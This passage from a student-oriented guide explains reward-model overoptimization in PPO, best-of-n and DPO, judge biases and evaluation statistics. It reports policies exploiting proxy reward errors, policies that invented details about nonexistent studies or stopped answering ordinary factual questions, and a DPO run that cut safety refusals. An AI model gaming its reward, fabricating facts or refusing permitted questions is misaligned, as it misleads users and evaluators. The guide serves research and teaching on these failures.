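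The first round shows clear overoptimization, with the average gold score falling below zero beyond about 200 nats. Several choices make such a fall likely. The proxy was tiny and had only 1,000 training pairs, fewer than the original study's proxies needed to begin learning much. The penalty was also almost absent, since at β = 0.0001 a drift of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02 points. These choices are a drawback in a study of how to build a good assistant, but they suit a student who needs to see the gold score start to fall.

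By the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Training each new proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked best, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. More data explains part of the improvement, since the last proxy had four times as many pairs as the first, but it can't explain all of it, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also did better than the first round's proxy. Training on fresh answers from an optimized policy seems to prepare the proxy for the mistakes in the answers it will score next.

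The choice of starting weights for each round also mattered. When the team continued from the previous round's policy, damage from early overoptimization carried over, and the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. When they instead started from a blend of the previous policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from, scores improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

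There is no comparison with a single round of 4,000 pairs, all written by the SFT model. If that did as well as four rounds of 1,000, there would be little reason to repeat the process. A student could test this by comparing two rounds of 1,000 pairs with one round of 2,000.

### When the gold score levels off

With a stronger proxy, the gold score may never fall. Wang and colleagues, whose best-of-n results appear in the previous section, also ran RLOO on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B policies, with proxies from both families and three seeds for each combination. In one Qwen run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The share of the proxy's gain that the gold score didn't match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Across the four combinations, the final share ranged from 41% to 66%. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau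 to the KL penalty. In a run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the gold score fell slightly after its peak.

A policy's behaviour can change a lot while its gold score stays flat. The researchers asked their policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. The SFT models invented details for 83% to 95% of them, and policies trained against the Qwen proxy did so for 97% to 100%. Training against the Llama proxy cut this to between 17% and 30%, but those policies also stopped answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama proxy to cautious advice.

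The same study weakens the case for ensembles. The researchers trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. Language-model judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone. The answers of the policy trained on both proxies also grew to an average of 728 tokens. An ensemble of two is smaller than Coste and colleagues would recommend, and only two seeds support the result. However, the two proxies had different pretraining, the property that helped most in the Google study.

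### Reward models that write a verdict

Newer systems often replace the scoring model with a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges on creative writing, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge fitted to Reddit votes on stories. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

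Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly. But policies trained with the direct judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Between steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating from its reasoning judge kept rising while its gold Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) fell from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the step-460 policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the step-320 policy.

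The overoptimization curve is striking, but the evidence for an advantage from direct judges is weaker. Raychev and colleagues have one training run per setting, and their gold judge also answers directly, so its ratings may have the same biases as those of the judges that did well. When they used a different Qwen3 judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, policies trained with direct judges won 42. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from such a policy opened with the same line, and the gold judge evidently did not penalize this repetition much.

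### Which experiment fits a small budget

| Study | Policy size | Published compute | Smallest useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 700 A100-hours for the best-of-n pool; no figure for PPO | one PPO run, perhaps 15 A100-hours |
| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | 35 A100-hours per seed for four rounds, plus 18 for gold scoring | one round with one seed, about 9 A100-hours plus scoring |
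| Wang and colleagues | 1.2 and 1.7 billion | 1,276 A100-hours in total | one RLOO run, 30 to 35 A100-hours |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | no figure | a new analysis of the released ratings, no GPU needed |

The estimate of 15 hours comes from taking the time for one round in Wolf and colleagues' study and scaling it by model size and number of steps. At that rate, the 48 runs in the ensemble comparison would take about 720 A100-hours. Raychev and colleagues' experiment is the least suitable for a small budget, because the gold judge alone takes up 64 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

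One round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment is the best choice for a first PPO curve. Its policy needs under 7 gigabytes for full training, and would still fit on a 24-gigabyte card with a second set of weights for the value model. The 18 hours of gold scoring look avoidable. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, an H100 should score the roughly 160,000 answers in about half an hour, so small batches or other overheads probably account for most of the time. Whatever the cause, testing on 500 prompts instead of 2,000 would cut the scoring time to a quarter.

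A team could predict that the gold score will peak later when the proxy is trained on more data, then test this by training proxies on 1,000 and 4,000 pairs and running PPO with three seeds for each. At 10 hours per run, the six runs would take about 60 A100-hours, or $180 at $3 an hour. If money remains, the team should next run PPO with an ensemble of five small proxies and the same three seeds. Five 44-million-parameter models add little to the cost of a run, and the new runs would test whether the ensemble delays the fall in gold score or only reduces the variation between seeds.

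## Overoptimization in DPO, where there is no separate reward model

PPO and best-of-n sampling can both exploit a reward model's mistakes. DPO trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but its policies also get worse when they drift too far from the reference model, often before the first pass through the data is complete.

### A reward fitted only to the answers in the data

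The DPO loss depends only on how the implicit rewards (β times the log-ratio) of the two answers in each pair compare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows the consequence with a prompt that has three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory judgements, A over B and B over A, so the loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, a policy that gives each 50% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on answer C, which nobody has judged.

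Consistent labels don't remove the problem. Suppose the only label is that A is preferred to B. A policy that gives A a probability of 60% and B 6% has the same loss as one that gives A 10% and B 1%, but the second policy gives the remaining 89% to a third response, C.

PPO limits this kind of drift because it computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy. DPO never samples from the policy. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy for that objective gives each answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

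A real language model can't set each answer's probability independently, so what it learns from A and B also affects C, though not always sensibly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit reward models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, because they relied more on the exact tokens. They did as well or better on maths and code.

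The same team trained Pythia 1B to tell valid routes through a graph from invalid ones. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but it could not write any valid routes itself. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that the policy's own answers are good.

The implicit reward doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own answers either. Its average over those answers is exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises whenever the policy drifts further, whether or not the answers improve. A separate reward model provides a more independent measure. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) investigated why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round on fixed data and found that the separate preference model used in the repeated rounds was a key factor.

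### A peak in the first quarter of the epoch

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, after an SFT stage on the same task. They used seven values of β and three losses. With m for the margin, the losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows
- IPO (identity preference optimization): (m − 1)², which is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it
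- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

There are 63 runs, one for each combination, and each lasts one epoch. For each run, GPT-4 Turbo compared summaries from the final model and four earlier checkpoints with those in the dataset, using 256 prompts.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs reached their highest win rate after about 25% of the epoch, and it then dropped while the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. With so few checkpoints per run, the true peak could be earlier.

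IPO drifted and overoptimized less than the other two, as its loss would suggest. But its target margin still allows a lot of drift when β is small. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 is a gap of 100 nats between the two log-ratios.

Model size mattered more. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models, had lower win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. This helps students, because the smallest model is the only one they can afford and also shows the effect most clearly.

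The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but can't show which of the two formulas describes DPO. The reinforcement learning formula also starts from zero, and an SFT model's win rate doesn't, so a student should subtract the SFT model's win rate before fitting.

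For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these metrics could not be used to detect its decline. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, the usual defence against overfitting, is therefore unreliable here. Correcting for answer length did not remove the rise and fall in win rate, although length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones.

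Each of the 63 settings had a single run, and with 256 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Small differences between DPO and SLiC therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a similar hump across so many runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports the hump, using three seeds per setting, a Llama 3.2 3B policy and a gold reward model as the judge. Its DPO runs at low β peaked after 30% to 40% of the data.

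### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, both answers can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −60 | −64 | −4 |
| Rejected answer | −62 | −75 | −13 |
| Difference | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The chosen answer is now about 55 times less likely, yet training looks successful. At β = 0.1, the margin has grown from 0 to 0.9 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.34. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 5.

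Similar answers make this outcome more likely. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO update moves the weights in the direction g₊ − g₋, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to:

chosen: |g₊|² − g₊·g₋

rejected: g₊·g₋ − |g₋|²

If the answers share much of their wording, their gradients point in similar directions and g₊·g₋ is large, so pushing down the rejected answer's log-probability also pushes down the chosen one's. Suppose |g₊|² is 4, |g₋|² is 16 and g₊·g₋ is 6. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by −2 units and the rejected one's by −10, so the gap grows by 8. The change in the gap equals |g₊ − g₋|², so it can never be negative.

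A second cause is the way a language model turns scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One large step to lower the last token's log-probability changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second token loses almost a third of its probability, although the step targeted only the last token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and reports that during DPO, probability concentrates on the model's most likely answer, while other answers, including preferred ones, become less likely.

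### Measurements in small models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the fall in the preferred answer's probability with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. The effect therefore doesn't require long answers or conflicting training examples.

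For ordinary answers, the team derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings, the vectors that a model computes at each token. If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is H₊·H₋ − |H₊|², which resembles the gradient formula with its sign reversed. They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on five groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

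In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report the largest recent measurement in a student-sized model. They trained Pythia 410M on about 5,000 Anthropic HH pairs for five epochs at β = 0.1. On average, the log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected answers by 26.35, so the gap grew by 14.45. Log-probability fell by 27.55 nats for unrelated text and rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely outputs. The size of the fall in chosen answers is not a precise target, because a sensitivity test in the same paper found a fall of 4.84 nats for plain DPO with the same amount of training.

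The change in the log-probability of chosen answers also varies between models and datasets. On the HH data, it fell by 6.24 nats in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 nats in LLaMA 7B.

Whether the fall is harmful is disputed. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some of it is necessary. If SFT has taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, those answers are roughly a sample from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then about −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their runs, win rates rose during the early part of this fall and dropped only later. The argument may also explain why chosen answers gained probability for one Stanford team, since its SFT stage had used a different dataset and the probability of those answers still had room to rise.

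Razin, Malladi and colleagues found a case where the fall made a model less safe. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and probability moved to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals.

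These results are compatible because the harm depends on which answers gain the probability that the chosen answers lose. A drop in the chosen answers' probability is a reason to read some of the policy's outputs, but it doesn't prove that the outputs have got worse.

Stopping the fall doesn't necessarily stop overoptimization either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, computed on the chosen answers, largely suppressed the fall. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested DPO with such a term, its win rate still declined at β = 0.01.

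### A student version with one run per beta

Rafailov and colleagues' evaluation needed about 80,000 GPT-4 comparisons, counting every checkpoint. A gold reward model makes that bill unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this purpose, used it to relabel the summary pairs, and then had it judge the policies. A student can follow the same plan with a downloaded reward model and one of the released 1-billion-parameter Pythia SFT models:

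1. Relabel the training pairs with the gold model.
2. Run DPO once for each β, at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.
3. Save about 12 checkpoints per run, with at least half of them in the first third of the epoch.
4. At each checkpoint, generate one summary for each of 512 held-out posts.
5. Score the summaries with the gold model, and average their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence.

Samples for the KL estimate must come from the policy's unaltered distribution, at temperature 1 and without cutting off unlikely tokens. Nguyen and colleagues print a KL formula in which one ratio appears to be inverted, which would overstate the divergence. Averaging the plain log-ratio over the samples avoids this problem.

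The learning rate should stay constant after warm-up. If it decays over the epoch, a checkpoint at 25% is not equivalent to a run that was meant to stop there.

Picking the best of 12 checkpoints also makes the peak look higher than it is, because the highest score is partly due to chance. A student can choose the peak checkpoint using half the prompts and measure the later decline on the other half. One run per β is enough to see the pattern, but two more seeds at β = 0.01 and 0.1 would show whether the timing of the peak is stable.

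Those nine runs would take 6 to 18 H100-hours, by the estimates used for the Reddit summaries. Relabelling the pairs adds about an hour, and generating and scoring the summaries should take less than an hour more. At $3 an hour, the whole experiment costs roughly $25 to $60. The predictions to write down are that a smaller β will produce a larger KL divergence, an earlier peak and a bigger drop by the end of the epoch.

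### Log-probability curves without any generated text

Measuring the fall in the log-probability of chosen answers requires no sampling, judge or gold model. The student passes held-out pairs through each checkpoint and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 pairs take a few seconds per checkpoint on an H100 with a 1-billion-parameter model, so these curves take less compute than any other replication target. Much DPO code already logs the figures for the training pairs, so a team that has finished a DPO run may only need to plot them.

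A run like Mouiche and Bahi's, with a 410-million-parameter model and 5,000 pairs, should take about an hour on a modest GPU. The plot should show the average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, plus two lines that help show where the probability goes. One is for paraphrases of the chosen answers, and the other is for the answers most likely under the SFT model, which the student generates once before training.

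The probability of the chosen answers may not fall, since it rose in some of the published runs. The student can use the similarity score, which takes one pass over the data to compute, to predict which way it will move. If the student runs DPO separately on the 512 highest-scoring and the 512 lowest-scoring pairs, the probability of the chosen answers should fall in the first run and rise in the second.

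## What it costs to measure whether a model improved

A lower DPO loss is weak evidence of better answers, so every replication needs a way to judge the answers. The experiments so far have used a known reward, a gold reward model, a language-model judge or human raters. Judges other than human raters usually take up a small part of a student's budget. It is harder to afford enough prompts and training runs to trust a small difference.

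### Four kinds of judge and their prices

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports what it cost to send the same prompts to seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model is usually a language model adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The table doubles the paper's prices for these models because a fair comparison shows the two answers in both orders. The other prices are estimates based on the H100 speed and price from earlier sections and on the assumption that human raters earn $15 an hour and spend two minutes on each pair.

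| Judge | Price per 1,000 comparisons | Known biases | What a win can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward, such as a sentiment classifier | under 1 cent | none, if the classifier's score is the goal | the algorithm optimises the reward it was given |
| Gold reward model with 8 billion parameters | about 2 cents | long answers; errors shared with the proxy | the answers improved by the gold model's standard |
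| Typed decision model | $0.04 to $0.40 | order, emotional tone, claimed popularity | this judge prefers the new answers |
| Language model from 2026 | $0.62 to $14.56 | emotional tone, citations, padding | this judge prefers the new answers |
| Human raters, one per pair | about $500 | haste, formatting, fake references | these raters prefer the new answers |

Among the 2026 language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 was the cheapest at $0.31 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $2.59 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $7.28 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These costs include the short explanation each judge wrote before its verdict, and long answers would raise them. The two cents for a gold model covers only the scoring, and loading the model will probably take longer than the scoring itself.

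The cheapest language model may be the best buy. On questions from public preference datasets, Sonnet 5.5 picked the answer labelled as better 80% of the time and Haiku 5.5 picked it 72% of the time. If a judge makes random errors at a rate e, the measured win rate is

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 0.5)

A true win rate of 60% would then appear as 56% with Sonnet and 54.4% with Haiku. Haiku would need about 1.9 times as many prompts as Sonnet to detect the same improvement, but each judgment costs 1/23 as much. Some of the labels may be wrong, so the judges' true accuracies are uncertain. The calculation fails if the judges' errors consistently favour one of the two models.

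### Order, length and tone

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models. It measured order bias as how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For GPT-5.4 it was 8.3, so a student who always put the trained model's answer in the favoured position could get a 58% win rate even if the two models were equally good. That 8-point difference is as large as many of the gains from DPO in the Stanford projects.

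Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, and averaging the two verdicts cancels a constant preference for one position. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal it. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet both had order biases above 10 points.

Newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. For the five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most six more verdicts in 100 than resending the same prompt did. For one typed decision model, the figure was 24. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, though this figure includes changes that happen by chance.

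Length bias may now favour shorter answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 language models penalised padding, sometimes rejecting the better answer because of it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but a judge that favours useful detail and penalises padding could also produce a correlation near zero. Many reward models still favour long answers, so a DPO model that writes more could score higher with Nemotron as the judge and lower with a new language model.

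A student can check this by fitting

log-odds of a win = a + b × (difference in length)

to the individual comparisons. The win rate at equal length is then σ(a), so a = 0.2 means 55%. Length can be part of what makes an answer good, so the adjusted figure belongs beside the raw win rate and shouldn't replace it.

Tone is harder to adjust for. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also sensitive to tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Preference training often changes tone, so it is worth reading a few dozen of the pairs that the trained model lost.

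Published rates of agreement between judges and people are also easy to misread. According to Norman and colleagues, a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs in MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the kappa presumably includes them, which would explain much of the gap. Anyone quoting a judge's agreement rate should therefore state how ties were counted.

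### How many prompts a comparison needs

A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The small-sample Stanford team's win rate of 83% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3.8 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%. That interval is far wider than the gap between the team's DPO and SFT models.

Reported confidence intervals are also worth checking. Another Stanford student reported that DPO beat SFT on 52.5% of 400 prompts, with a 95% interval of 49.4% to 55.6%, or 3.1 points either side. With 400 prompts, the margin should be about 4.9 points. Getting it down to 3.1 would take about 1,000 prompts.

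Comparing two models takes more prompts than measuring one. Suppose the SFT model's true win rate against a common opponent is 60% and the DPO model's is 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate prompts for each model, a student needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 prompts per model.

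Testing both models on the same prompts helps because some prompts are easy to win and others are hard, whichever model answers. Let D be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models beats the opponent. Only those prompts carry information about which model is better, and the number needed becomes

n = 7.84 × [ D − (p₁ − p₂)² ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of prompts on which the two results differ | Prompts needed |
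|---|---|
| 47% (the two results are unrelated) | 1,470 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

A DPO model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, so the two models' results should often agree. A student can estimate D from a 100-prompt pilot before paying for the full test.

Testing only whether DPO beat SFT doesn't require the common opponent. Detecting a true head-to-head win rate of 55% takes about 780 prompts, and 1,000 prompts are enough to detect 54.4%. With 400 prompts, the true rate has to be about 57% to be detected, and some of the Stanford teams measured lower rates than that. When a reward model scores the answers, the average difference in score is often more sensitive than the win rate. It needs about two-thirds as many prompts if the differences are normally distributed, although a few extreme scores can cancel that advantage.

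### Why more prompts don't replace more seeds

Adding prompts gives a more precise measurement of one trained model, but it can't show how much the result would change with another seed.

Suppose win rates vary between training runs with different seeds by a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true average is about 60%. One run tested on 1,000 prompts estimates that average with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Testing the same model on 10,000 prompts only reduces the error to 2.1, because the variation between seeds remains. Testing three runs on the original 1,000 prompts reduces it to 1.9 or less, with less than a third of the judging. The extra runs also take more training time, so a student whose budget covers only one PPO run may have to describe the result as a finding about that run.

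Papers usually report the mean and standard deviation over seeds, but the standard deviation describes how much single runs differ and isn't a 95% interval for the mean. For three runs, that interval is

mean ± 4.30 × standard deviation / √3

The multiplier is much larger than 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Li's three corrected DPO runs have a standard deviation of 0.61, so the interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the mean. With five runs and the same standard deviation, it would be half as wide.

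With so few runs, a report should also list every result. On Reddit summaries, two Pythia runs collapsed and two didn't, which an average would have hidden. When DPO and SFT are both trained several times, it is best to compare each DPO run with the SFT model it started from, then average the differences.

### A score that fell from 0.61 to 0.1125

Stanford student Gao's UltraFeedback score fell from 0.61 at the poster session to 0.1125 in the final evaluation, while the stated target fell from 0.30 to 0.10.

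Gao also cut SFT from five passes over the data to three and DPO from two passes to one between the two scores. Gao lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.01 and shrank a buffer of old preference pairs for extra training from 20,000 pairs to 1,000. Gao credits the lighter settings with better results, but the two scores can't show this because the test changed along with the model.

The effect of the test can be estimated from a model that the ORPO team had scored on both versions of the leaderboard. Its score fell from 0.725 to 0.19, a drop of 2.42 in its log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 − p)). If the new leaderboard differs only in using a stronger opponent, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that every model's log-odds would fall by the same amount. Subtracting 2.42 from the log-odds of Gao's 0.61 gives a predicted score of 0.12, close to the actual 0.1125.

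The new leaderboard could therefore explain nearly all of the fall, and there is no sign that Gao's final model was much better or worse than the earlier one. By the same conversion, the final target of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.56 on the old leaderboard, so it was harder to reach than the earlier target even though the number was lower.

None of this shows what the course changed. New prompts, a different judge or a different limit on answer length could have had a similar effect, and the conversion relies on a single model. The earlier target is also puzzling, because the targets in the Stanford handout were 60% on UltraFeedback and 0.30 on Countdown. Either the course had already changed the UltraFeedback target or Gao quoted the Countdown target.

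The final leaderboard appears to have used 400 prompts, because every published score from it is a multiple of 1/400. Gao's score of 0.1125 would then be 45 wins, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14%, so passing the 0.10 mark was partly luck. The team with the flat DPO loss had 39 wins, one short of the mark. Gao's version with the replay buffer had 42 wins, three fewer than without it. Replay had also scored lower at the poster session, 0.54 against 0.61. Comparisons within one leaderboard are fair, so these two results are mild evidence that replay didn't help.

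Submitting the poster-session model to the final leaderboard would have separated the effect of the new settings from the effect of the new test. A student can do the same by saving old checkpoints and rescoring them whenever the judge, the prompts or the length limit changes.

### When the judge resembles the training reward

A judge that shares the training reward's errors counts gains from exploiting them as improvement, as in the film-review experiment. Suppose RLOO raises the average reward by 1.0, with 0.4 from real improvement and 0.6 from exploiting errors. The same reward model, used as the judge, would measure a gain of 1.0. A judge with half of those errors would measure 0.7, and one with none of them would measure 0.4.

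The clearest case is the Stanford student who trained a model directly on Nemotron's scores and then tested it with Nemotron. Shared training data can have a similar effect. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron reward model entirely on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, according to its *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*. If a student fits a reward model to HelpSteer2 and uses Nemotron as the judge, the two models will probably share some errors. Nemotron scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, but that doesn't rule out shared errors, and reward models score about 20 points lower on the benchmark's harder successor.

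The same can happen with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. A judge from the same model family may reward the features that the policy learned from those labels.

Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompt effects.

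Panels of judges have the same weakness. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%. The panel then costs three times as much as a single judge and is only about two percentage points more accurate.

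It is better to train on one measure and report another. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct with its reward model and reported the result on Arena Hard, a separate benchmark. A student who has used one judge to compare pairs of responses can have a second, unrelated judge compare 200 of the same pairs. If the win rate is 65% with the first judge and 50% with the second, most of the apparent gain may come from the first judge's preferences. Having people compare a small sample of the pairs would help decide which judge to trust.

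### A minimum protocol

For a comparison between SFT and DPO, the following is enough to make a result interpretable:

1. Choose 1,000 test prompts before training and keep them out of both training and tuning. Use the same sampling temperature and answer limit for every model.
2. Compare each DPO model directly with the SFT model it started from, even if the test also includes an outside model such as Qwen Instruct.
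3. Show a pairwise judge both answer orders. Count a win if the DPO model wins both times and half a win if the verdicts split. A reward model that scores answers separately needs only one pass.
4. Report the median length of each model's answers, the share that reach the limit, and the win rate adjusted for length.
5. Give a 95% interval for each run by resampling whole prompts, keeping both orders of a pair together. Print the result for every seed, and base any claim about the method on the variation between seeds.

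The report should also name the exact version of the judge and include its prompt. With three seeds, the protocol takes 6,000 judgments. At the October 2026 prices, those cost about $2 with Claude Haiku 5.5 or $44 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

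## Why training runs fail within a term, and how courses have responded

Judging a finished model costs a few dollars, but producing one can take several attempts, and some failures appear only after a day of GPU time. The table compares the seven replication targets. Run times marked "Est." are estimates, and the others come from published work or student reports.

| Target | Models in memory | GPU hours for one run | Runs needed for the claim | Typical failure | When it shows |
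|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on film reviews | 2 | 0.7 (RTX 4090) | 12 | KL divergence grows with little gain in reward | first checkpoints (est.) |
| DPO for instructions, 0.5 billion | 2 | 2.7 (L4) | 7, with SFT and controls | wrong prompt format or missing stop marker | first sampled answers |
| PPO on GPT-2 with a classifier | 4 | 1 to 2 on a modest card (est.) | 12 | beta too small, text turns to gibberish | within the first hour (est.) |
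| PPO on Reddit summaries, 1 billion | 4 | 23 to 65 (H100, est.) | 4 | policy exploits the reward model | many hours in (est.) |
| Best-of-n curves | 1 at a time | 4.5 for a pool of 1,024 answers (H100, est.) | 1 pool, 12 proxies | gold score never falls | when the curve is complete |
| PPO overoptimization, 410 million | 4, then the gold model | 9 to 10 (A100, est.) | 6 | gold score levels off | after gold scoring |
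| DPO overoptimization, 1 billion | 2 | 0.7 to 2 (H100, est.) | 9 | peak falls between checkpoints | after gold scoring |

A failure usually wastes more time the later it shows up. A wrong prompt format wastes only minutes if someone reads the first answers, while a PPO run on Reddit summaries can use up a day of H100 time before anyone sees that the text has collapsed. Best-of-n is an exception because, although its failures show up last, the team can score the same pool again with a weaker proxy.

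### Data and formatting errors

Stanford warned that most errors come from badly built datasets. It also barred its teaching assistants from looking at project code, so teams had to find such errors themselves.

The earliest sign of failure is often in the first batch, before any training. If a prompt fills the length limit, its preference pair has no answer tokens left. Both of the pair's log-ratios are then zero whatever the model does, so its DPO loss stays at 0.693. If a third of the pairs have this fault, the average loss can't fall below 0.23. Printing a decoded batch with the tokens that count towards the loss marked exposes the problem in a minute.

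A second quick test is to train on the same ten pairs for a few hundred updates. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss should fall from 0.693 to below 0.1, which takes a gap of about 22 nats between the two log-ratios. If the loss doesn't fall that far, the code is probably masking the wrong tokens or failing to update the weights. The test needs a reasonably large β, because at 0.01 the same loss would require a gap of 225 nats.

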